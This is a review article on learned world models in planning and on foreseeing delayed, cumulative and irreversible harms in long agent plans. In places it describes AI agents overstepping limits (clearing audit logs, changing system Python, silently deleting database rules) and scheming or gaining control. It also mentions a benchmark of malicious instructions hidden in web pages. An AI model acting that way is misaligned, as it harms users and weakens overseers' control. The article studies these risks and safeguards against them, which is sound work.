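In the first version, the model chooses an action and predicts its result, whereas in the second it predicts what the camera will record next and then infers which action would produce that result. Predicting video also gives the network much more to learn from, because an action for a robot arm may consist of seven numbers, while an image contains hundreds of thousands.

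| Approach | Main work in training | Work at each decision | Changing the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning at decision time | World model | Search over many rollouts | New scoring rule |
| Training in imagination | World model, then a policy on its rollouts | One pass through the policy | Usually more training |
| World-action model | One model of video and actions | Generating actions, often with video | New instruction, if the model can follow it |

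Generating video at every decision is slow and may not be necessary. Zhu describes Fast-WAM, a model that learns to predict both video and actions but generates only actions when it runs. It is competitive with models that generate both, which suggests that much of the benefit of predicting the future comes from what the network learns in training.

### How much of MuZero's success came from search?

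MuZero can use its tree search in three ways. During training, the search chooses the actions that produce new data and provides the improved choices that the policy learns to copy. After training, it chooses the agent's moves. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched these uses on and off separately and tested each version on eight tasks, including Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board and control of simulated bodies. On the scale below, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is that of the full system.

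| Version | Search improves the policy | Search chooses training actions | Search chooses test actions | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| Data | No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

The first three versions all acted from the policy alone when tested, but each of the two ways of using search in training still added at least 20 points. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that search is most useful during learning. Comparing full MuZero with a policy trained without search would therefore overstate how much search at decision time helps.

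Deep search was often unnecessary. Looking two steps ahead during training worked surprisingly well even in Go, and simple searches did as well as complex ones except on the hardest reasoning tasks. Hamrick and colleagues also tested trained agents on new mazes. With a good enough model, planning made up for small differences from the training mazes, but it was not enough for agents to perform well in very different ones.

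MuZero's policy was trained at length on each task, so search had less to correct. Search may help more with a robot policy trained only to imitate demonstrations.

### Robots that compare a policy's proposals

Recent robot systems often combine a policy with a world model. The policy proposes several action sequences, and the world model predicts their results and picks one. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this without changing the policy's weights, and also used the world model to refine the proposals. The combination consistently beat behaviour cloning alone in simulation and on real robots.

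*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measured the gain from looking ahead on 16 simulated tasks, using a version of the robot policy π0. The policy alone succeeded in 65% of episodes. When it proposed eight action sequences at each step and a world model chose the one predicted to come closest to a target, success rose to 77%, and performance did not fall on any task. With the same proposals and targets but an untrained world model, performance was worse than with the policy alone, so the gain depended on what the model had learned.

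On seven tasks with room for improvement, using the world model to choose among the policy's proposals achieved 82% of the gain that Alrasheed and colleagues got by testing every proposal in the real simulator. This takes little computation, since simulating eight proposals for five steps each requires 40 predictions. But it helps only when the policy proposes something useful. The world model raised success from 25% to 49% on variants of familiar tasks, while success on tasks with new objects or movements stayed near zero with or without it.

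The main weakness of this result is that the targets came from an expert's run through the same episode. Each target was a subgoal a short way ahead, which a robot on a new task wouldn't have. Alrasheed and colleagues showed how much this help matters by removing the policy and planning with CEM alone:

| Rollout length | Target | Replans from new observations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | Final goal | No | 23% |
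| 5 steps | Final goal | Yes | 30% |
| 30 steps, same computation | Final goal | Yes | 47% |
| 30 steps, six times the computation | Final goal | Yes | 52% |
| 5 steps | Expert subgoals 5 steps ahead | Yes | 76% |

In a further experiment, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned world model with the real simulator, which makes no errors, and kept the rollouts at five steps. Success was 92% when the target was five steps ahead but only 41% when it was 20 steps ahead. The learned model reached 40% at 20 steps, so better predictions would hardly have helped, and something other than compounding error seems to make distant goals so difficult.

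The problem is that scoring a short rollout by its distance to a faraway target penalises any detour that helps only after the rollout ends. Making the predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but didn't extend the distance at which it could reliably distinguish expert actions from random ones. Longer rollouts did extend it, even though they accumulated more error.

World-action models seem well suited to this kind of selection because they both propose actions and predict the results. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, Cosmos Policy, on simulated household tasks. At each of 48 decision points, they sampled 16 action sequences and ran every one in the simulator, letting the same policy finish the task each time. Choosing a sequence at random would have succeeded 68.9% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the best possible selection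 method, which would choose a successful sequence whenever there was one.

Real selection methods fell far short of this. In a separate test on 24 tasks, the model succeeded in 65.9% of trials with a single sample per decision. Yuan and colleagues then tested 17 ways of scoring the predicted images to choose among four samples. The best method, which used the model's own value estimate, reached 66.8%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

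Part of the explanation is that at 42 of the 48 decision points, the 16 sequences either all succeeded or all failed, so the choice between them didn't matter. The scoring methods also had little information to use, since the model's released version outputs only one future moment per sample. One method used a vision-language model to rate progress, and it gave all four samples the same score at 79% of decisions. Scoring was easier for Alrasheed and colleagues' world model, because it could compare each prediction with an image of the next subgoal.

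### Planning only at some steps

If looking ahead helps only at certain moments, an agent can save time by planning only then. *Imagining Before Acting* (Pan, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a system that does this, called ForesightIL. It simulates action sequences from an imitation policy and ranks them by the estimated number of steps left to the goal. This kind of score addresses the weakness that Alrasheed and colleagues found in visual similarity, which can be misleading when the route includes a detour.

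ForesightIL also predicts the world model's error from the network's internal activity, and switches to full planning when the predicted error is high. This performed as well as planning at every step, with about half as many full searches and up to half the computation. ForesightIL did substantially better than behaviour cloning on four sets of simulated tasks and two real-robot tasks. An undated project page for ForesightIL, *Latent World Models Enhance Imitation Learning with Foresight*, gives an average gain of 29% across three simulated and two real-robot tasks.

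Unfamiliar situations probably cause trouble for the policy as well as for the world model, which would explain why it helps to search hardest where the model is least reliable. A high predicted error would then also mark the steps where the policy's first suggestion most needs checking. Thrun and colleagues, by contrast, had suggested looking less far ahead with a poor model.

Other systems wait for signs that the policy itself is failing. *Back on Track* (2026) uses a learned estimate of whether the policy can still complete the task from a given state. It uses this estimate both to monitor the robot and to score plans, so CEM searches for actions that lead back to a state the policy can handle. The method also favours action sequences similar to those in the training data, to make CEM less likely to exploit errors in the world model. *Test-Time Planning for Robust Imitation* applies a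 similar idea to driving, searching for corrective actions when the policy starts to fail.

### Does every capable agent contain a world model?

A policy that never searches may still have learned what its actions do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, such a policy must have learned this, and that an outsider can recover the knowledge by observing which actions the policy chooses for different goals.

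The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and rules that don't change. The agent can observe the whole state and can get from any state to any other. Its policy is deterministic and takes a goal as input. A goal is either a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one position and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is its failure rate relative to a perfect agent.

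The cup's table breaks one of these conditions, because a fallen cup can't return. Suppose instead that there are walls at both ends, and that a push sometimes slips and moves the cup two places. To find out how often the agent expects a right push from position 2 to slip, an outsider can give it this goal:

- either wait first, and then have at most k of the next 20 right pushes from position 2 slip
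- or push left first, and then have more than k of them slip.

The agent can't control the slips, so it does best by choosing the more likely option, and its first action reveals which one it chose. If the true slip rate is 10%, the chance of at most one slip in 20 is 39%, and the chance of at most two is 68%. A perfect agent would therefore push left when k is 1 and wait when k is 2. This switch shows that two slips in 20 is typical, which suggests a slip rate of about 10%. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result recovers the whole world model.

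An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly different k, which makes the estimate less accurate. Richens and colleagues limit the error as follows:

$$\big|\hat P-P\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

P is the true probability of a given result and $\hat P$ is the estimate. For a slip rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.045 for an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 subgoals. An agent with δ = 0.9 has the same limit with goals of up to 901 subgoals. So even an agent that usually fails must have learned a good model if it can maintain its success rate on long enough goals.

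Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.001, the limit for the first agent is 0.0047, almost five times P, so an agent can meet the theorem's standard of competence without having learned that a rare accident is possible. Agents that optimize only for the next state are another exception. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can act optimally with a policy that contains no information about these probabilities.

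They also tested the method on small simulated environments with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, so the agent may act partly at random and may see only part of the state. The result requires δ to be below one half, because otherwise an agent that tossed a coin between the two options could meet the standard and reveal nothing. The paper also shows that for agents without randomness, goals with only two alternatives are enough, and the error then falls faster as goals get longer.

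Cifuentes explains why the extension to partial observability is weaker than it sounds. The goals refer to the true states, so an agent could achieve one without knowing it had done so. There is also no penalty for taking a long time, so after its first action, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random. It only needs to judge which option is more likely. If the goals instead referred to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment.

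Neither version shows that an agent uses its model to plan, as Richens and colleagues note. The theorem is about the information in a policy and applies regardless of how the policy works. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy it without simulating anything. The result means that training without an explicit world model doesn't avoid the difficulty of learning how the environment behaves, but it doesn't settle whether searching with that knowledge would improve the agent's choices.

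### Language models as world models

In a web browser or a command line, actions and observations can both be written as text, so one language model can act as both a policy and a world model. Zhu describes training on records that list a task, an observation, an action, the next observation and so on. The model learns a policy by predicting the next action, and a world model by predicting the observation that follows, such as a web page or the output of a tool. Ordinary text also describes many actions and their consequences, but Zhu cautions that a model can write a plausible continuation without reliably predicting the results of unfamiliar actions.

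WebDreamer, a 2024 system for web agents, uses a language model as a simulator. Suppose the task is to buy the cheapest blue kettle in an online shop:

1. A language model reads the current page and suggests a few actions, such as sorting by price or opening the first result.
2. For each action, it writes a short description of the page that would probably follow.
3. It scores each description by how much closer the agent would be to completing the task.
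4. The agent takes the best action, reads the real page and starts again.

This is MPC with sentences instead of latent states. It is most useful before actions that the agent can't undo, such as placing an order. Also in 2024, Google DeepMind applied a similar idea to chess and other board games, using a language model to predict the board after each move in a tree search. A chess position contains everything needed to predict the board after a given move, but the next web page may depend on stock levels or a database that the agent can't see.

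### Agents that misuse a perfect simulator

Agents face obstacles besides prediction errors. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents benefit from a world model that is always right. They gave nine vision-language models four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, navigating a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm and solving Sokoban puzzles. Before each real action, an agent could try an action in an exact copy of the environment.

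The table shows average success without and with this option, and the share of tasks in which the agent used it at least once.

| Model | Without simulator | With simulator | Used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
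| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator, and only the two GPT-5 models improved. The loss was up to 5% according to the paper's abstract, but Llama-4-Maverick's average fell by eight points. The simulator clearly helped on some individual tasks, such as the frozen lake, where GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89%.

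Qian and colleagues also asked the models questions about pictures and let them use a video generator as the world model. Five of the nine models used the generator in fewer than 1% of cases, and GPT-5 never used it. Access to the generator made almost no difference to accuracy.

According to Qian and colleagues, agents misused rollouts about 15% of the time. Some simulated the same thing repeatedly without making progress, and others misread the results. Agents also tended to test a single idea and look for confirmation instead of comparing alternatives. Requiring a simulation before every real action lowered success further.

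Agents that simulated more often succeeded less often. This alone doesn't show that simulation does harm, since agents may simulate more when they are confused or the task is hard. Comparing agents with and without access to simulation gives better evidence, but it may also be flawed because Qian and colleagues' procedure counts simulated and real actions towards the same step limit. An agent that simulates a lot may therefore run out of steps. GPT-5 was the newest model tested, so the results may not apply to later models.

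### Training agents to look ahead

Qian and colleagues suggest that agents need training in when to simulate and how to use the results. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method of this kind, ITP, in which the agent learns how many steps to look ahead at each decision. ITP's world model is a language model trained on expert demonstrations and the agent's own attempts.

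The expert demonstrations don't show how far ahead an agent should look, so the first stage of training creates these labels:

$$\tilde K_t=\arg\max_{0\le k\le K_{\max}}\big[\log p(a_t^*\mid s_t,\hat\tau_t^{(k)})-\lambda k\big]$$

Here $a_t^*$ is the expert's action, $\hat\tau_t^{(k)}$ is a rollout of k steps and λ is a small penalty per step. The formula selects the rollout length that maximizes the agent's likelihood of choosing the expert's action, minus the penalty. In the second stage, the agent learns to predict these labels and to copy the expert. In the third, it practises in the real environment, with a reward for success and a penalty for every step it takes or imagines.

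A second version needs no training of the agent. Instead, the agent is instructed to choose a rollout length, simulate that far and reflect on the result before acting. Liu and colleagues tested both versions on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The results below are for agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small language model.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
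|---|---|---|
| ReAct (reasons before acting) | 19% | 19% |
| RAP (tree search with the language model as world model) | 29% | 12% |
| ITP without agent training | 41% | 25% |
| Imitation of experts | 71% | 52% |
| Best other trained method | 82% | 61% |
| ITP with agent training | 89% | 68% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the untrained version's gains solely to looking ahead. But its world model had learned from expert demonstrations in the same environments, a source of knowledge that ReAct lacked. The trained version's lead is also hard to interpret. Without the third stage, practice in the real environment, its success on ALFWorld fell from 89% to 71%, the same as for plain imitation. That practice was therefore essential, and an agent with the same practice but no world model might also have improved a good deal. The rollouts used for the labels also follow the expert's actions, which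 the agent doesn't have at test time. This may be one reason the first two stages achieved so little by themselves.

The evidence for choosing the rollout length case by case is stronger. Among fixed lengths, success on ALFWorld was highest at three steps and fell beyond that, as the predicted states became less accurate. The adaptive agent did better than any fixed length and used less computation than long fixed rollouts. It also beat an agent that chose its rollout lengths at random, so varying the length doesn't by itself explain the improvement.

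*Internalizing the Future* (2026) trains a language agent to make predictions without a separate simulator. Before each action, the agent writes down what it expects to happen, along with a few keywords and how confident it is. Training rewards the agent when the keywords match what happens later and teaches it to give realistic confidence levels. An agent with well-calibrated confidence could rely less on its doubtful predictions. The agents in Qian and colleagues' study often failed to use correct predictions.

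A language agent can also base a plan on a state it has made up. If it wrongly imagines that a door is unlocked, every later step may depend on going through that door. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) addresses this by adding a small world model trained on how the environment really changes. The small model outlines the plan, and the language model fills it in while keeping its imagined states consistent with the small model's predictions. On four sets of planning problems in which states and actions form a network, this consistently raised success and stopped more of the invented states from spreading through the plan, with modest extra computation. The open web would be much harder to model because a small model would have far more pages and actions to learn.

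## How do harms add up over a long plan, and can a world model foresee them?

The score a planner maximises usually measures progress on a task. To avoid harm, the planner also has to predict the harm and give it enough weight. Long plans make both difficult, in ways that depend on the kind of harm.

A *repeated* harm is small each time but adds up. For example, a robot that scratches a table slightly with every push will ruin it after a thousand pushes. A *delayed* harm appears some time after the action that causes it. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that clears a computer's logs, which does no damage until someone needs them for an audit. An *irreversible* harm is impossible or very hard to undo. In another example from the paper, an agent gets a project running by changing the version of Python that the operating system relies on. The change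 breaks other services, and the repair may require reinstalling the whole system. This harm is also delayed, because the change looks like a harmless upgrade at first.

### How small risks add up

Risks accumulate as well as damage. If each step of a plan has a probability p of causing a serious accident, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one accident in H steps is:

$$P(\text{accident})=1-(1-p)^H$$

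| Steps | Risk of 0.1% per step | Risk of 0.001% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 4.9% |

A 0.1% risk of an accident at each step makes an accident more likely than not over 1,000 steps, even though the risk seems negligible for one step. Keeping the total risk under 1% requires a risk of about 0.001% per step, a hundred times lower.

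Small risks, such as a 0.1% chance of an accident per step, are hard to learn and test. A world model that never predicted an accident would still be right about accidents in 99.9% of steps, so the omission would barely change its average prediction error. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.001% per step would take about 300,000 independent steps without an accident.

In practice, steps are rarely independent. Suppose one table in ten is wet, each push on a wet table has a 1% risk of breaking the cup, and pushes on dry tables are safe. The average risk is still 0.1% per push. But over 1,000 pushes, an accident is almost certain on a wet table, so the total chance of an accident is only 10%, compared with 63% if the steps were independent. If someone replaces every broken cup, the robots still break an average of one cup per 1,000 pushes, but one robot in ten breaks about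 ten cups and the others break none.

Earlier steps can also make later ones more dangerous. If each push loosens a table leg, so that the risk per push rises steadily from 0.1% to 0.2% over 1,000 pushes, the chance of at least one accident is 78%.

A planner that knows only the average risk of each step can't calculate the total. With 0.1% per step over 1,000 steps, it could be as low as 0.1%, if accidents always happen at every step or at none, or as high as 100%, if exactly one step always goes wrong. But the sum of the risks is an upper limit in every case:

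$$P(\text{accident})\le p_1+p_2+\dots+p_H$$

A risk of 0.001% per step therefore keeps the total at or below 1% however the steps depend on one another.

### Budgets, limits and recoverable states

Planners usually represent harm as a safety cost, $c_t$, which they keep separate from the reward so that a large reward can't make up for serious harm. They then apply one or more of these rules to each candidate action sequence:

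$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}c_t\Big]\le d,\qquad c_t\le \ell\ \text{ for every } t,\qquad s_H\in R$$

The first rule sets a budget d for the expected total cost. The second sets a limit ℓ for each step. The third requires the plan to end in R, the set of states from which the agent can still get back to safety.

Here is how the three rules treat three plans, with a budget of 5 and a limit of 1 per step:

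| Plan | Budget | Limit per step | Recoverable end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch the table 1,000 times, at a cost of 0.01 each | Rejected (total 10) | Allowed | Allowed |
| Knock hard against a cupboard once, at a cost of 3 | Allowed | Rejected | Allowed |
| Drive down a ramp too steep to climb back up, with no damage so far | Allowed | Allowed | Rejected |

Each rule rejects a plan that the other two allow, so a careful planner would need all three. But even together, they can miss a rare disaster. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a plan can stay within a limit on expected cost and still have a small chance of catastrophe. For example, a plan with a certain cost of 1 has the same expected cost as a plan with a 0.1% chance of a cost of 1,000 and otherwise none.

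A planner could distinguish these two plans by limiting either the probability of a large cost or the average cost in the worst 1% of cases. That average is 1 for the first plan and 100 for the second. Both measures require good estimates of rare outcomes, which are the hardest for a world model to learn. Wang and colleagues add that a risk allowance of 5% is meaningful only if violations actually occur 5% of the time.

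A risk budget also has to cover the whole task. Suppose an agent makes a new plan every ten steps, and each plan is allowed a 1% risk of an accident. Even if every plan stays within that limit, the chance of an accident can again reach 63% after 100 plans, or 1,000 steps. To prevent this, the agent would have to subtract the risk it has already taken from the allowance for later plans.

Model predictive shielding puts the rule about recoverable states into practice. Before each action, the agent checks that it would still have a safe backup plan afterwards, and if not, it carries out the existing backup. This works only if the agent has time to switch. Even replanning after every step can't prevent a collision if sensing, computing and braking together take longer than the time left before it.

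Stopping is also not always a safe backup. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, warns that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with something. So the developer has to define what counts as safe for each task.

All of these rules also depend on what the safety cost measures. If it counts only collisions, the planner will accept plans that spill a drink or squeeze an object too hard.

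### Harms that are far away in time

Many planners discount later rewards and costs, which keeps the total finite when a task has no fixed end. With a discount factor of 0.99, a harm of 100 at step 500 counts as:

$$100\times 0.99^{500}\approx 0.66$$

If the planner subtracted harms from rewards, an immediate reward of 1 would outweigh this harm. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 increases the harm's weight almost a hundredfold, to 61.

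A planner ignores any harm beyond its horizon unless it adds an estimate of later harm. LeWorldModel's plans, for example, cover only 25 basic actions. As the agent acts and replans, the harm eventually comes within the horizon, but by then the agent may already have made it unavoidable. A longer horizon would include the harm, but it would also give prediction errors more time to grow and the search more errors to exploit.

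A short horizon can also make an agent safer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a hypothetical highly capable agent that acts indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead. It would never develop new abilities that become useful only after more than N steps, so its overseers would have fewer long-term schemes to look for. A mistake in its reward for far-off events would have no immediate effect on safety. If the agent came into conflict with people, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

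Holtman's main concern is an agent that pursues a badly specified goal very effectively, while the examples above concern agents that cause harm because they don't foresee it. Shortening the horizon reduces the first danger but increases the second. One possible compromise is to count rewards over a short horizon and harms over a longer one, and to use predicted harms only to reject plans. An agent that instead tried to minimise all future harm might again have a reason to scheme, for example to gain control over whatever could cause the harm. The compromise also requires leaving out any estimate of rewards beyond the short horizon, since that would bring back long-term goals.

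### Harmful compared with what?

A planner also needs to know which bad outcomes to blame on its own actions. *Counterfactual harm* compares an action with a *baseline*, which is what the agent would otherwise have done. The action is harmful if the outcome is worse than it would have been under the baseline. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, define the expected harm of action a relative to baseline b as:

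$$\Omega(a,b)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;Y_b-Y_a)\big]$$

$Y_a$ and $Y_b$ are the outcomes of the same case under the two actions, where 1 is good and 0 is bad. Because the formula never goes below zero, a benefit in one case can't cancel a harm in another.

Whether an action counts as harmful can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose a cup is about to slide off a tilting table. The cup will fall if a robot waits or pushes it right, but pushing it left will save it. Pushing right does no harm compared with waiting, because the cup would have fallen anyway, but it does do harm compared with pushing left.

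The choice of baseline matters even more in a long plan. If the agent compares its next action with doing nothing from now on, damage it has already set in motion appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. If an agent cleared the logs yesterday, every action available today would lead to the same failed audit, so none of them would count as harmful. To include the damage, the agent would have to compare the whole plan with what would have happened if it had never started the plan.

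Measuring counterfactual harm has the same problem as the wet and tilted tables, because success rates alone aren't enough to determine what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose half of all cups survive action a and half survive the baseline. If the same cups survive both, the action does no harm. But if the action breaks every cup that would have survived the baseline and saves the rest, the expected harm is 0.5.

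Bellot and colleagues give upper and lower limits for the harm that an AI system expects from its own decisions, based on how often each decision succeeds. The limits printed in their theorem appear to contain a slip, because they give a harm of 1 when both actions always succeed. The standard limits are:

$$\max\big(0,\;P(Y_b{=}1)-P(Y_a{=}1)\big)\;\le\;\Omega(a,b)\;\le\;\min\big(P(Y_b{=}1),\;P(Y_a{=}0)\big)$$

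On a *causal* account, an action does harm if it actually caused a bad outcome. Suppose a robot knocks a cup off the table a moment before a second robot would have done the same. On the counterfactual account, with waiting as the baseline, the first robot did no harm, because the cup would have broken anyway. On the causal account it did, because its push broke the cup. This matches most people's judgement better, but it requires a theory of causation and a standard for which outcomes are bad. Bellot and colleagues note that cases where the counterfactual account seems incomplete are one reason to consider alternatives.

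### Rejecting unsafe actions when the truth is known

The most direct way to test whether a world model foresees harm is to compare its predictions with the actual outcome of every candidate action. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) does this in simulated systems whose rules are fully known. Its motivating example is an agent that updates a database as requested but silently removes a rule that other services depend on, so the harm appears only a step or two later.

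Madapathi built seven random systems, five with 10 variables and two with 20. Each variable's next value depends on the current values of a few others, plus some noise. An action sets one variable to a chosen value, and the effects then spread to other variables over the following steps. The planner works as follows:

1. It receives six candidate actions and simulates the effects of each for three steps.
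2. It rejects every candidate for which a particular variable, the safety variable, is predicted to reach a dangerous level.
3. From the remaining candidates, it picks the one with the best predicted result for the task.
4. If no candidate remains, it defers, which means that it doesn't act.

In a quarter of the 300 test episodes for each system, none of the candidates was safe, so deferring was the right choice.

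AC-LSCM, the world model Madapathi wanted to test, has a separate small network for each variable and learns which other variables affect that variable. When an action sets a variable, the chosen value replaces that network's prediction. The three comparison models each treat the action as an ordinary input to a single large network. Madapathi also tested each of them with a correction that sets the chosen variable to the right value, so the network predicts only what follows.

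No planner avoided every harm, because they all started from noisy observations. Madapathi therefore measured *excess violations*:

$$\frac{v-v_{\text{true}}}{v_{\text{none}}-v_{\text{true}}}$$

Here v is the share of episodes in which the planner chose a harmful action, $v_{\text{true}}$ is the share for a planner that simulates the true system, and $v_{\text{none}}$ is the share for one that predicts no change. In one of the 20-variable systems these shares were 21.3%, 16.0% and 27.3%, so the excess was 0.47. The averages were:

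| World model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-LSCM on the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Best rival, with correction | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| AC-LSCM on learned latent factors | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The difference between 0.25 and 0.31 could be due to chance, since AC-LSCM was safer in only 8 of 15 paired comparisons. The evidence is stronger for actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training. On these actions, AC-LSCM was safer than the best rival in 13 of 15 comparisons on the smaller systems. The gap between 0.41 and 0.53 comes from only two systems. AC-LSCM also reached the goal in 73% of episodes on the smaller systems, close to the maximum of 75%, so it did not achieve these results by deferring more often.

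AC-LSCM had lower three-step prediction error than its rivals in all 396 comparisons, but here too, better predictions led to only modest gains in planning. Giving it the true links between variables lowered the excess only slightly, to 0.24 and 0.34, so most of the remaining errors must come from noise and imprecise predictions rather than wrong links.

The version with learned latent factors did worse than every rival. It encodes the observed variables as an equal number of latent variables, then applies an action on observed variable 3, for example, to latent variable 3. Nothing in training makes the two correspond, so the model often simulates the wrong action. Applying the same correction as for the rivals halved its excess on the smaller systems, from 0.68 to 0.34. Two of the rivals also use latent states but learn from data how actions affect them, so the result doesn't count against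 latent world models in general.

An earlier version of the paper reported a violation rate of 0.5% for AC-LSCM and 18% for a transformer, a 36-fold reduction. Madapathi has withdrawn that claim after finding two faults. The earlier AC-LSCM had learned no links between variables, and Madapathi had misread its error score as a sign of success. The test was also meant to measure foresight but required none, because each action directly set either the safety variable or the goal variable. The test's dangerous values lay outside the range used in training, and when Madapathi moved them inside that range, the transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

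The new test measures foresight, but only over three steps. Madapathi acknowledges that the simulated systems favour AC-LSCM because they follow the same kind of rules it assumes. Deferring also carries no penalty in these systems, whereas it isn't always safe for a robot carrying a load to do nothing.

### Predicting the risks of computer actions

SafePred, the system that Chen and colleagues present, uses a language model as a world model for agents that operate a computer. For each proposed action, the language model receives a description of the screen, the task, the current plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of safety policies. It then does the following:

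1. It describes what will change on the screen immediately.
2. It describes the long-term effects, such as whether the action creates obstacles or can't be undone.
3. It lists the policies that the action would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score.
4. If the score is too high, it explains the problem, and the agent revises its plan and proposes another action.

In one case, the agent was about to type a placeholder password into a command. The language model predicted that the password could later leak through logs or shared code, so the agent stopped and waited for a person to enter the password. SafePred checks every action automatically, so it doesn't depend on the agent deciding to run a simulation. The language agents in Qian and colleagues' study often failed to run one.

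SafePred's long-term prediction is a single written judgement rather than a rollout. Chen and colleagues chose this to avoid compounding error, but it leaves SafePred with no estimate of when a harm will occur and no way to add up small risks across steps.

SafePred was tested on 100 computer tasks from OS-Harm, a safety benchmark, with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. Of these tasks, 44 were classed as long-term risks because a bad action would, for example, hide a security problem or make later review harder. HarmonyGuard, an existing system, judges actions only from the current situation.

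| Safeguard | Complied with policies, all 100 tasks | Complied, 44 long-term tasks | Completed, 44 long-term tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 41 | 10 |
| General safety instructions | 95 | 44 | 1 |
| List of policies | 92 | 41 | 8 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93 | 41 | 3 |
| SafePred | 99 | 44 | 11 |

On the 44 long-term tasks, SafePred raised compliance from 93.2% to 100%, a difference of only three tasks. General safety instructions also reached 100%, but SafePred had the advantage that the agent still completed some of its work. Chen and colleagues report a 35% success rate for SafePred on these tasks, but that is its rate for all 100 tasks, and no whole number of successes out of 44 gives 35%. Their other figures imply 11 successes, one more than with no safeguard.

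The results are much clearer for immediate risks. WASP tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in web pages. On this test, policy compliance was 54.8% without a safeguard, 92.9% with HarmonyGuard and 97.6% with SafePred. On OS-Harm, SafePred used almost twice as many tokens as an agent without a safeguard and took about three times as long.

A language model judged whether the agent had complied with the policies. Nobody checked whether the predicted long-term harms would have happened, for example by continuing the simulation until an exposed password leaked. The figures therefore show that the agent broke fewer rules, and the long-term benefit depends on whether those rules are good. Chen and colleagues say that existing benchmarks contain no delayed or cumulative harms, which makes it hard to test whether a model can foresee them.

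### Simulating the social effects of advice

Advice can cause harm through what people do with it, possibly years later. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict such harm by having a language model generate events that might follow from an answer.

1. A language model writes a first answer to a request.
2. A second model, the simulator, lists events that could follow if someone acted on the answer, then events that could follow from those, and so on.
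3. The simulator rates each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and places it days, months or years ahead.
4. It takes the most likely and serious events, identifies the groups of people they would affect, and describes each group's concerns.
5. The first model uses these descriptions to revise its answer.

The simulator rates the likelihood of each event given the events before it, so a long sequence can be unlikely even if every step is likely. If each of five events has an 80% chance of following from the previous one, the whole sequence has a 33% chance. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model this uncertainty.

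GPT-4o judged which of two answers was better for 100 requests from each of three existing safety benchmarks. The table compares the paper's method with a debate between several copies of a model, one of the strongest alternatives tested. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Benchmark | Vicuna: better | Vicuna: worse | GPT-4o-mini: better | GPT-4o-mini: worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 92% | 2% | 99% | 0% |
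| SafeRLHF | 76% | 14% | 61% | 18% |
| WildGuardMix | 54% | 25% | 50% | 39% |

These results provide little evidence about long-term foresight. AdvBench consists of openly harmful requests, which a model can recognise without predicting their effects years later. The Vicuna model tested was also an "uncensored" version, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. The method did worst on WildGuardMix, where long stories often disguise the harmful request.

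Sun and colleagues therefore built a more relevant test, with 100 requests that seem harmless but could lead to harm if someone followed the answer. Their method classified these requests more than 20% better than the alternatives did. However, a language model wrote the requests and suggested possible long-term consequences, which human annotators read before choosing the labels. This may favour a method that generates the same kind of consequences.

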